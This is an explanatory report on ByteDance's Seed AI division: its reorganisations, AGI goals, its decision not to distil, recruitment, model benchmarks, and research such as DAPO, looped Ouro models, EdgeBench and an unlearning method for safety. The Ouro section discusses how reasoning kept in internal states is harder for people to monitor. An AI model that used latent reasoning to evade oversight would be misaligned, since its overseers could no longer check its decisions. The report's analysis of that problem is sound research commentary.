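# ByteDance Seed: its organisation, AGI goals, models and approach to safety

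## How Seed is organised, what it says about AGI, and whom it hires

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company that owns the video apps TikTok and Douyin. It also runs Doubao, one of the most popular AI assistants in China. ByteDance Seed is the company's AI research division, and its models power Doubao and many other ByteDance products.

Seed mainly builds foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, images or other data. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people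 across most intellectual work.

ByteDance has described Seed mostly on web and recruitment pages, in a 2025 reply to the press and in one long talk in December 2026. Most outside knowledge of who runs which parts of Seed comes from Chinese media quoting unnamed staff or leaked emails. These accounts agree on the outline but differ on several numbers.

### From AI Lab to Seed

ByteDance set up its first AI research department, AI Lab, in 2016, which worked largely for existing products. Before 2023, about ten of the roughly 100 people in the lab's language group studied large language models, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 that draws on the business publication LatePost. In 2023 ByteDance formed Seed as a separate division for foundation models, and a sister unit, Flow, for applications. Seed's first head, Zhu Wenjia, had joined ByteDance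 in 2015, worked on recommendation algorithms and run its news app Toutiao. Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*, also relaying LatePost's reporting, describes both units as independent of the existing businesses and free of their pay scales and evaluation rules.

Wu Yonghui joined in February 2025. ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program*, a recruitment page from that year, describes him as head of fundamental research and a 17-year Google veteran whose last role there was vice president of research at Google DeepMind. Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* cited insiders who said Wu would replace Zhu as head of Seed. ByteDance replied on the record that Wu would lead basic research and Zhu would lead model applications, with both reporting to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. TechNode, citing the news site Jiemian, added that several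 technical leaders moved from Zhu's reporting line to Wu's. The insiders were closer to the eventual result, as Zhu began reporting to Wu instead of Liang in October 2025, according to 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*, a commentary based on leaked emails and press reports.

Wu reportedly began by talking one to one with more than 100 core researchers, and found strong people in groups that cooperated badly. 雷峰网 reports that in 2025 Seed sorted its research into three tiers: Edge for long-term exploration, Focus for the next generation of models, and Base for training and delivering the current one. It also reports that Wu had teams share data and code, and that some groups that had met every three months began reporting monthly, and core teams about every two weeks.

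In the second half of 2025, a larger Doubao model became unstable in training, and several teams reportedly spent about three months changing its architecture and data before it could launch in early 2026. Reporting on Seed rarely names its critics, but Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, said in an interview that some technical proposals went through months of discussion and checking before the team chose the original option anyway.

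Seed reorganised again in August 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new first-level departments, and 钛媒体 names their heads.

| Department | Reported head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Data for pretraining, from teams that had handled text, code, vision and speech separately |
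| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to raise the models' basic abilities |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Agents and models for office and business use |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Conversational models for consumer products |

A fifth department, for alignment and preparedness, followed in October. The new structure puts the same kind of work for different media under one manager and divides post-training by customer. Seed's founding head now runs only one of the departments.

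雷峰网 reports that Seed has about 1,000 people, citing its own understanding rather than a company figure. A June 2025 headline collected in DoNews' *字节Seed* mentions an expansion that might exceed 300 people. It is unclear whether that number means new hires or a total, so the two figures are hard to compare.

### The goal, and the gap

Seed has described its aim in much the same terms for years, with very little detail. ByteDance Seed (2025), in the introduction to its GitHub page, calls the team "dedicated to discovering new approaches to general intelligence", and the Chinese version adds the pursuit of intelligence's upper limit. An earlier version of *Seed Edge*, ByteDance Seed's page for its long-term research programme, used the bolder phrase "dedicated to establishing general intelligence". Liang Rubo reportedly told staff in early 2025 that pushing the limits of intelligence should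 come before product measures such as Doubao's daily users.

Zhu said much more in a talk on 3 December 2026, at the award ceremony for ByteDance's research scholarships. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) calls the talk management's first systematic public account of the division's technical thinking. Seed then posted the text on its official account (王, 2026, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*), so the talk counts as an official company statement.

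凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026) reproduces the full text of the talk. Zhu opened by suggesting that the present wave of AI might match or exceed the scientific revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Zhu said that AGI, if it arrives, could help cure diseases, find new materials and uncover physical laws, and that ByteDance had therefore chosen to pursue the upper limit of intelligence. Zhu did not define AGI or say when it might arrive. The risks Zhu discussed were commercial, and the word "safety" does not appear in the talk.

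Zhu acknowledged that ByteDance is fairly far behind the "Frontier Labs", which 邓 and 张 explain as meaning companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhu attributed the gap partly to those labs starting earlier, having more resources and getting more valuable data from their users. They had also bet on giving models more computation when answering by the second half of 2024, and AI coding then advanced faster than ByteDance expected.

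Data may be the largest difference. Zhu cited an industry guess that the leading labs pretrain on close to 200T of data (presumably trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process), several times what Chinese companies use. At least half of that may be synthetic, or written by models. To get 100T of good synthetic data, a lab might have to generate 1,000T and discard most of it. These are a competitor's estimates, which the leading labs have not confirmed, but they show how Seed's management sees its competition.

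### The decision not to distil

Zhu conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, but said that Seed had discussed it internally and decided against it.

The reason Zhu stressed most is that distillation makes improvements in pretraining hard to measure. To find out whether a change in pretraining data helped, a team puts the old and new base models through the same post-training and compares the results. If that post-training includes several trillion tokens of high-quality output from a stronger model, both versions improve quickly, and the team can no longer tell how much of the result comes from its own pretraining. This is a real problem, though a careful lab could limit it. The lab can test the base model before post-training, and Zhu cited one such test, the fall in Seed's pretraining loss (the model's error in predicting data) during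 2026. It can also keep one version free of distilled data for comparison, though this takes more computing. Loss is an imperfect guide to how a finished agent will perform, so distillation would still hide some of the effect of pretraining.

Zhu also argued that a team learns no method from distillation. The copying lab sees the teacher model's outputs but not how its developers produced the data behind them, so it gains no coherent body of experience to build on. This seems the strongest part of the case for a lab that wants to lead, since imitation offers no obvious way to surpass the model being imitated. It is weaker for a lab that first has to catch up, which could distil now and spend the time it saves on original research. Apart from the loss of clear feedback, Zhu did not explain why a lab could not do both.

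The remaining reason is Zhu's forecast that models will do more of their reasoning in internal states, making it less readable and less valuable to copy. Distillation works best when the teacher model writes out its reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the answer. Seed is itself developing architectures that reason internally, such as Ouro. However, a lab could still copy final answers, and the forecast is little evidence of whether distillation would have been worthwhile in 2025 or 2026.

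The decision seems to rule out only learning from other companies' models, which is narrower than the slogan "no distillation" suggests. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Foundation Model Campus Recruitment* lists "more advanced model distillation techniques" among its research directions. This need not contradict the decision, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Training on synthetic data from a lab's own models is a similar practice, and Zhu presented the leading labs' skill at making such data as an advantage. 雷峰网's *赌注十万亿* gives another argument for the policy, that models trained repeatedly on machine-written data lose rare knowledge and degrade. Zhu did not use that argument, and it would count against much of the synthetic data that Seed wants.

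The policy first became public through a leak. In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told a Seed meeting that the division would not rely on distillation even if it fell behind rivals for a time. *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (罗, 2026), published by the Beijing News, gave a similar account from ByteDance insiders, who said Zhang wanted patience and did not want to use others' output to gain a temporary place in the rankings. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) noted that the original report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Zhu has since stated the policy on the record in a talk, but the accounts of Zhang's remarks still rely on anonymous sources.

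It is less clear whether Seed has always kept to the policy. 雷峰网 quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese company who said that ByteDance did distil at first, until Zhang changed course. In the same article, a person close to Seed says that GPT-generated training data was banned as early as April 2023. These accounts could both be true if the ban followed some early use, but neither can be checked. Employees also told the outlet that people inside ByteDance see the refusal to distil as one reason Seed's language models trail those of other Chinese labs.

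Zhu acknowledged that ByteDance could not be certain of reaching the world's leading level, and that if its own research fell behind, the company could end up in a very passive position or "pay a heavy price". Zhu still hoped to catch up with the leading labs soon. Zhang, the founder, is reportedly less hopeful. According to 字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026), Zhang thinks Seed will match the state of the art in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

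### Money, scale and protected time

Seed has given up the short cut and is relying on scale. Zhu said that reaching the upper limit of intelligence requires growth in model size, computing and data. In Zhu's view, small models may do well on everyday tasks but can improve only so far on rare ones, while a larger model can learn from valuable signals that appear only sparsely in its training data. For the same reason, ByteDance has not invested in any outside developer of general-purpose models, preferring to concentrate its resources.

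Those resources are large, but reports disagree on the amount. According to 邓 and 张, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion for the year and $100 billion for 2027, the latter about four times the 2025 level. In August, 雷峰网 put 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at more than 200 billion yuan, or somewhat under $30 billion. The figures may differ partly because they cover different kinds of spending, and Bloomberg's were for plans still under consideration. Both reports cover ByteDance as a whole, and neither shows how much Seed receives.

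Zhu said only that Seed wants its next base model to have more parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. TechNode reports early discussions of a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, with no official announcement. 雷峰网, citing the Financial Times, gives a figure of 10 trillion, compared with 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's K3. Even the lower figure would be a big step, but the plan looks far from settled because the reports differ by a factor of two.

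How much of this is possible may depend on chips. 雷峰网 reports that US export controls keep ByteDance from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips and leave it with the weaker H20. Zhu said that Chinese chips might provide key support for large-scale training, and that Seed had already used them to pretrain its Seed-OSS models, released in 2025.

ByteDance launched Seed Edge in January 2025 for long-term research. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed Edge for AI innovation aiming for AGI* (2025) contrasts it with the company's earlier habit of building models quickly with fewer resources. Zhu said that Seed had abolished OKRs (the periodic targets that many technology firms set) and performance reviews there to fully protect long exploration. ByteDance Seed's current page, *Seed Edge*, however, promises "extended evaluation cycles with no OKRs or semi-annual reviews", which suggests that the work is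 still evaluated, but less often. It also promises computing resources for each project. The unit's output so far includes Ouro and EdgeBench, a test of how agents learn from their environment.

Several Chinese articles repeat the claim that Zhang, ByteDance's founder, gives half his time to Seed. 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？* traces it to a podcast remark by Xu Xin, an investor who was urging another founder to spend less time on management. The claim may be right, but it comes from one investor, not from ByteDance.

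### Top Seed, pay and departures

Seed's best-known hiring scheme for young researchers was Top Seed. According to 心月, in *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才*, it began in May 2024, sought the top 5% of talent in large models, and had about 30 places for new PhDs in the class of 2026. Research internships followed in July 2024, at first for PhD students only. ByteDance (2024) promised interns the same computing power and data as full-time staff and a year of mentoring, with up to two months to explore, about four to settle on a question, and the rest to produce results. Interns could choose their own topics within the programme's main fields. ByteDance Seed's later *Top Seed Talent Program* sent applicants who wanted to work on AI safety to a different ByteDance scheme, although the 2025 list of Top Seed topics had included language model interpretability. By November 2026, Seed's careers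 page listed a separate drive to hire ten alignment and preparedness researchers.

On 1 April 2026 ByteDance Seed opened a single campus recruitment scheme for foundation models, which absorbed the Top Seed programme (ByteDance Seed, 2026). The new scheme also takes undergraduates and master's students. Applicants usually have three to five technical interviews and one with human resources. The posts are in China, Singapore and the United States.

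ByteDance promises high pay on its recruitment pages, described as "top pay for top talents" in the first version of its *Top Seed Talent Program*, but gives no amounts. 雷峰网 reports that some new PhDs earn a million yuan or more a year. Seed's staff also have their own incentive scheme, which 邓 and 张 call "Doubao shares". LatePost reported that Guo Daya, a researcher hired from the AI company DeepSeek, could earn an average of 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, though Wang (2026) notes in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* that this figure depends on the value of stock options.

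Qin Yujia joined ByteDance through Top Seed in July 2024 and by August 2026 headed Product Posttrain-Work. Before joining, Qin had earned a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua University and released open-source agent tools. At Seed, Qin worked on UI-TARS, an agent that operates a computer by reading the screen and clicking and typing as a person would. In 2025 ByteDance was already presenting Qin to applicants as a researcher they could work with. Qin's rise is weak evidence about the typical recruit, because it is a single success that the company chose to advertise. The recruitment pages give no figures on how many recruits stay.

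Seed has also lost some of the people it relied on to attract recruits. gmt8press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025) counts seven core researchers who left in 2025. They included Qiao Siyuan, who went to Meta; Jiang Lu, who went to Apple; and Tian Zhi, who had been a Top Seed mentor. An April 2026 report listed by DoNews put departures at more than 70 in about a year, 30 of them to Tencent. That would be roughly 7% of a staff of 1,000, which does not look like an exodus, but both numbers are unofficial, and the seniority of those leaving probably matters more than the rate.

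The losses continued in the autumn of 2026. Huang Wenhao, who ran model evaluation, left and may start a company, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026), which adds that ByteDance has been using gains on stock options to keep people. 字母榜 reports that Zhou Chang, who came from Alibaba and led work on images and video, also left. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* interprets Zhou's exit as a victory for home-grown staff over outside hires in a dispute about technical direction. But 雷峰网 reports that accounts of the departure conflict and that nobody has confirmed a link to the August reorganisation, which moved part of Zhou's work into the main language-model group.

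## The models and research, as Seed's own papers describe them

### Names and versions

ByteDance uses the name Doubao for both its assistant and a brand of models. Fortune dates the assistant to August 2023 and notes that ByteDance also offers its models to other companies through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Seed numbers the models in its own series, so one model can have several names. The model Seed calls Seed2.0 is Doubao-Seed-2.0 in the text of Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026) and Doubao 2.0 in its headline. The brand also covers more than language models. Yicai's *火山引擎推出新一代豆包语音合成模型Seed TTS 3.0* (2026) describes a speech generator from 1 December 2026 as a Doubao model.

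DoNews dates the language model Doubao 1.5 Pro to January 2025. Doubao 1.8 followed on 18 December that year, according to Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Releases Doubao Large Model 1.8* (2025). *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) argues that many real uses need an agent rather than a model that only answers single prompts. Agents have been a major focus of every main release since then.

Seed2.0 came out on 14 February 2026. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), ByteDance put the model's Pro and Code versions into the Doubao app and its coding tool TRAE, and sold access to the full series through Volcano Engine. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) names rare knowledge and complex instructions as the main difficulties, and says Seed chose its benchmarks by first identifying what users needed.

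Seed2.1 followed on 23 June 2026 and is still the latest numbered generation. 钛媒体 reports that ByteDance upgraded 2.1 Pro in September, but that Doubao 2.2, planned for August, had not appeared by early December. The models change more often than their version numbers do. According to Huanqiu, Volcano Engine offers Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a version for coding and agents that it planned to update two to four times a month.

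### Seed2.1 and its scores

Seed2.1 comes in two sizes, Pro and the cheaper Turbo. Its results page and release post omit both models' parameter counts and the amount of data and computing used to train them. The reseller CometAPI lists Pro's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, as 256,000 tokens. At launch, Pro cost 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens. Volcano Engine said this made it almost 80% cheaper to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

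ByteDance Seed's results page, *Seed2.1*, compares the model with three American rivals. The table below shows some of the scores, where higher is better. For tests that also allow tools, the table uses Seed's main figure rather than the higher one in brackets.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Seed2.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | Knowledge | 70.8 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 76.6 |
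| BeyondAIME | Mathematical reasoning | 87.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Agent Startup Bench | High-value work | 68.8 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 45.7 |
| xDailyBench | Office work | 61.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 35.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing whole code projects | 47.0 | 58.2 | 45.1 | 33.4 |
| SWE-Atlas | Debugging | 35.2 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 23.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | Science questions with images | 81.6 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| BabyVision | Basic visual perception | 73.7 | 22.2 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
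| ERQA | Spatial reasoning | 72.0 | 52.5 | 64.5 | 70.8 |

Seed2.1 Pro is strongest on images, where it leads on all eight benchmarks on the page, though two of those leads are less than half a point. On the ten benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, office work and code, it leads only on Agent Startup Bench. It trails Claude Opus 4.7 on all four coding benchmarks. At the launch event, Volcano Engine claimed that the model beat the older Opus 4.6 on several tests.

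The page omits the prompts, number of attempts and computing budget behind each score, as well as who ran the tests on the rival models. All of these can change a score by several points, so the narrow leads mean little. The losses are more believable, because Seed had no reason to understate its own model's performance. The overall pattern is probably real too, since test settings alone are unlikely to explain differences as large as those on BabyVision. The scores cannot show how well the model does on work outside the benchmarks, or whether similar questions appeared in its training data.

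Seed also relies on tests that it wrote itself. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) identifies four in-house benchmarks: SeedClawBench for practical assistance, Image2FloorPlan for drawing floor plans from photographs, CreativeWork for office and design software, and MSQA for knowledge of different cultures. Such tests can help a team check whether a new version has improved at something its users want. They are poor evidence for ranking companies, because the same team chooses the tasks and what to train for. Seed's best answer to this worry is its result on Agents' Last Exam, an external test on which it says Pro was in the top tier. Seed argues that developers had little time to optimise for this benchmark because it was so new.

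The release post also describes an initiative called "Seed for Seed", in which Seed2.1 helps build its successors. Working as an agent, the model helps design evaluations, write training data, improve the code for reinforcement learning and reproduce methods from published papers. Some of these tasks last dozens of days, and several agents may divide the work. Seed says this speeds up development but does not say by how much.

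### DAPO: reinforcement learning for reasoning

Seed describes its methods in more detail in its research papers than on its product pages. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at Seed and Tsinghua University, gives a full method for training a model to reason, and the team released its code and data. DAPO builds on GRPO, a method from DeepSeek. For each mathematics problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program checks whether each is correct. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is positive if it scores above the group's average and negative if it scores below, and training makes the answer's tokens more or less likely accordingly.

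DAPO maximises this objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the new probability of a token divided by its probability before the update. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The clip function removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update. DAPO makes four changes to GRPO:

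- **A higher upper limit.** GRPO uses the same limit in both directions, typically 0.2. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise only to about 1.2% in one update, so unusual ideas spread slowly and the model's answers become too alike. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28.
- **Dynamic sampling.** If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. DAPO discards these groups and draws more problems until the batch contains only mixed results.
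- **Equal weight for each token.** GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group, which lets training reward good reasoning and discourage rambling in long answers.
- **A gentler penalty for length.** An answer that hits the length limit may contain sound reasoning, and marking it simply as wrong misleads the model. DAPO instead applies a penalty that grows gradually as the answer nears the limit.

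The team tested the recipe on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by adding one change at a time. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each problem in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off for length | 36 |
| + higher upper limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
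| + equal weight for each token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same starting model, and DAPO passed that score in half as many training steps. The table is good evidence that the whole recipe works on this kind of problem, but weaker evidence about each part, because the team added the changes in a single order. Dynamic sampling might have added less than eight points if it had come first. The test also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points.

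Seed built DAPO on VeRL, a reinforcement learning framework it released in 2024. In the December talk that 凤凰网科技 reproduces, Zhu Wenjia called VeRL one of the main open-source tools of its kind.

### Ouro: running the same layers again

Zhu presented computing efficiency as a main focus of Seed's research. One example is Hyper-Connections, a 2024 design that replaces the single stream of information between a model's layers with several parallel streams. Zhu said it led to later work at DeepSeek. Another example is Ouro, which Seed Edge released in October 2025.

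Ouro models pass each token through the same layers several times, rather than once as in a normal language model, so they can do more computation without storing more parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and another with 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both normally run their layers four times, which gives effective depths of 96 and 192 layers. After each loop, a small added component estimates whether the model has done enough computation, so that processing can stop early for easy inputs.

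The team trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens and found that it matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. This saves a lot of memory but less computation, since four loops take roughly four times as much computation per token as one. In controlled experiments, looping helped models combine the facts they had but not store more of them, which may explain why Ouro's gains were largest in reasoning.

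The researchers tested Ouro's safety by giving it a standard set of harmful requests and varying the number of loops. Its responses became less harmful as the loops increased, even beyond the four used in training, where its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks began to fall. This is encouraging, but the test covered only small models and direct requests, so it provides little evidence about whether a capable agent would pursue a harmful aim of its own.

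The researchers also tested whether the model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that it produces the answer rather than justifying one already chosen. For comparison, they asked a Qwen model that writes out its reasoning to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, and could usually predict its answer from its internal state before it had written any reasoning. In Ouro, the answer they could read from an early loop often differed from the answer in a later one, so the extra loops were affecting the decision.

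That makes Ouro's internal reasoning more faithful in a narrow sense, but harder to oversee. People can read the steps a normal reasoning model writes, though these are sometimes misleading. To follow Ouro's reasoning, they must decode its internal states, and the experiment recovered only the answer forming at each loop, not the reasons for it. This oversight problem is becoming more important, as 凤凰网科技 mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar architecture.

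### EdgeBench and a scaling law for agents

DAPO improves a model during training, and Ouro gives it more computation for each token. *EdgeBench* (2026) studies what happens after training, when an agent works on one problem for many hours. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the agent can learn from test results, notes and its own earlier attempts.

The benchmark has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and Seed has released 51 of them. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Each agent works for at least 12 hours in an isolated workspace, where it can run its own tests freely. It can submit work to a separate judge, which holds the hidden test cases and returns a score or other feedback. The main experiment tested five models, none of them Seed's. After 12 hours Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.3 out of 100, followed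 by GPT-5.5 with 48.4, GPT-5.4 with 39.3, GLM-5.1 with 37.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 31.0.

Progress on a single task was often uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the score that the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time the agent takes to reach half of that score, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the score rises. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent that reached half of $S_{\max}$ after one hour would reach three quarters after three hours and nine tenths after nine.

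Seed explains the curve by treating a task as a network of linked parts. Solving one part helps the agent unlock neighbouring parts, so progress is slow at first, when the agent has solved little, fastest in the middle, and slow again at the end, when little remains. Seed also assumes that the space to search grows rapidly as the parts get harder, which is why progress depends on the logarithm of time. According to the paper, the law can fail where tasks have strong bottlenecks or agents progress through them at very different speeds.

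The curve fits very closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. But several S-shaped curves would fit well, because a best score so far can never fall and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps. In Seed's own comparison, the typical error was 0.390 points for its chosen curve and between 0.398 and 0.404 for three alternatives. There is strong evidence for some curve that levels off, but little for this exact formula.

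Seed also used the first 6.5 hours of each run to predict the rest, with a typical error of less than one point. This result is useful, but the test was easy because the models' scores rose by only about 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. Longer runs support the law better, as the same curve fitted 80 tasks over 28 hours and 18 tasks over 72 hours, although with fewer models.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) makes a different objection, that the law describes the shape of improvement but gives no reference for judging when an agent has slowed down too much. A flattening curve could mean that the agent is wasting time or that few points are left to win. The paper rates agents by Elo, the system used for chess players, and compares their progress with what repeated independent attempts would achieve.

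*EdgeBench* does include one comparison of this sort. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. This is probably the paper's clearest evidence that agents learn from experience rather than just getting lucky after many tries. Memory also helped. On 42 tasks, a version of Opus 4.8 with a context of a million tokens stayed about four to six points ahead of one with 200,000.

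The paper's most widely applicable claim is that newer models learn faster. Seed picked 18 tasks on which models had similar scores at the first attempt, then measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a trend line fitted to the leading models showed it doubling roughly every three months. More of the newer models' submissions improved the score, though these models did not always submit more often. The trend covers only 18 tasks and about seven months, so it is a weak basis for long-range forecasts.

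### Open weights, video, robots and proteins

Seed-OSS is the model outsiders can examine most directly, because its weights are public. NVIDIA's *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct* lists 36 billion parameters, a context of up to 512,000 tokens and a setting that controls the length of the model's reasoning before it answers. Its pretraining on Chinese chips shows that they can support a complete run at this size, but not that they can handle a model with trillions of parameters.

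Seed has also worked on language models that do not write one token at a time. One is Seed Diffusion Preview, an experimental model for code. The Seed language team's page, *LLM*, gives its speed as 2,146 tokens per second, 5.4 times that of a comparable token-by-token model.

Seed's technical position may be strongest in video. Seedance 2.0 produced clips of 4 to 15 seconds with sound, and users could guide it with up to nine images, three videos and three audio clips. 钛媒体 reports that Zeng Yan, who now leads Seedance, had argued during its development for a larger model with at least 200 billion parameters. Seedance 2.5, released in July 2026, generates 30 seconds at once and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips, according to TechNode (2026). 陈 and 高 (2026) report in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* that, according to people close to Volcano Engine, Seedance and the image generator Seedream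 accounted for more than half of the tokens used by Doubao models. Seed is also working on live conversation, and in August it released SeedRealtime, which takes in sound and video while it responds, according to Hsiao (2026) in *ByteDance's new "watch and listen" AI signals a broader Chinese push*.

The robotics and biology work is harder to judge. Zhu said that Seed trains its general model to control robots directly, without a separate component for movement, and that Seed had made progress with this approach but had not yet disclosed it. Zhu also said that a general model had run a scientific workflow to design proteins for several targets, partly using Protenix, an earlier open-source Seed system. An outside contract laboratory had reportedly confirmed the designs, and Seed might soon publish the results. Laboratory confirmation would be much better evidence than a simulation, but Zhu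 did not say how many designs failed. Anew Labs, a separately run ByteDance company, has four drug programmes, none of which has reached human trials.

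## What Seed has said and published about safety

Before October 2026, a group called Responsible AI handled safety work at Seed. *字节Seed单设安全部门* (郑, 华尔街见闻, 2026) describes it as an established team, but little else about it is public.

ByteDance researchers were publishing on safety by 2023. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) describes an attempt to make language models forget harmful behaviour by training them only on bad examples. The researchers gave their affiliation as ByteDance Research in San Jose, California, and experimented on Meta's models. So the study shows what ByteDance was working on in the year it formed Seed, but it is not evidence of how Seed has trained Doubao.

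### Unlearning from bad examples

At the time, developers usually made models safer with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. RLHF needs both good and bad answers, and developers often have to pay people to write the good ones. They can collect bad answers much more cheaply from user complaints or red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Yao and colleagues argued that a developer with little money should stop harmful answers first, because one harmful answer can destroy more trust than hundreds of good answers build. They accepted that the model might then respond to a harmful question with nonsense.

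Their method starts from gradient ascent. Normal training changes a model's parameters to lower its loss on a text, which makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent raises the loss instead, so the text becomes less likely. On its own this soon ruined the model's answers to ordinary questions too, so the researchers combined three terms in each update:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\epsilon_1\nabla L_{\text{fgt}}-\epsilon_2\nabla L_{\text{rdn}}-\epsilon_3\nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

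Here $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters at step $t$, and the three $\epsilon$ values set the weight of each term. If $L(x,y)$ is the model's loss on answer $y$ to question $x$, the terms are:

$$L_{\text{fgt}}=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{fgt}}}L(x,y)$$

$$L_{\text{rdn}}=\sum_{x\in D_{\text{fgt}}}\frac{1}{|Y_{\text{rdn}}|}\sum_{y'\in Y_{\text{rdn}}}L(x,y')$$

$$L_{\text{nor}}=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{nor}}}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(y_i)\,\|\,p_{\theta_t}(y_i)\big)$$

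$L_{\text{fgt}}$ pushes the model away from the harmful answers in the set $D_{\text{fgt}}$. The minus sign turns ordinary training into gradient ascent. $L_{\text{rdn}}$ trains the model to give unrelated but grammatical answers, $Y_{\text{rdn}}$, to the same harmful questions, which helps it keep its ability to write coherent text. $L_{\text{nor}}$ uses a set of normal questions and answers, $D_{\text{nor}}$. For each token $i$, it penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of the original model.

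While developing the method, the researchers found that training may need to continue after it appears to have worked. In one small model, the loss on harmful answers had risen to about 60 after some 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful answers until about 1,000 batches. They also found that the normal examples should have the same format as the harmful ones. If the harmful examples are questions and answers and the normal ones are passages from books, the model can learn to react to the format without unlearning the harmful content.

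They then tested three models on harmful questions that had not been used in the unlearning. A separate moderation model judged 200 answers from each.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After unlearning without the unrelated answers | After the full three-part method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |

Yao and colleagues also trained one of the models, OPT-1.3B, with RLHF. Full RLHF left 7.5% of its answers harmful. Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time RLHF did, and they concluded that it achieved better alignment.

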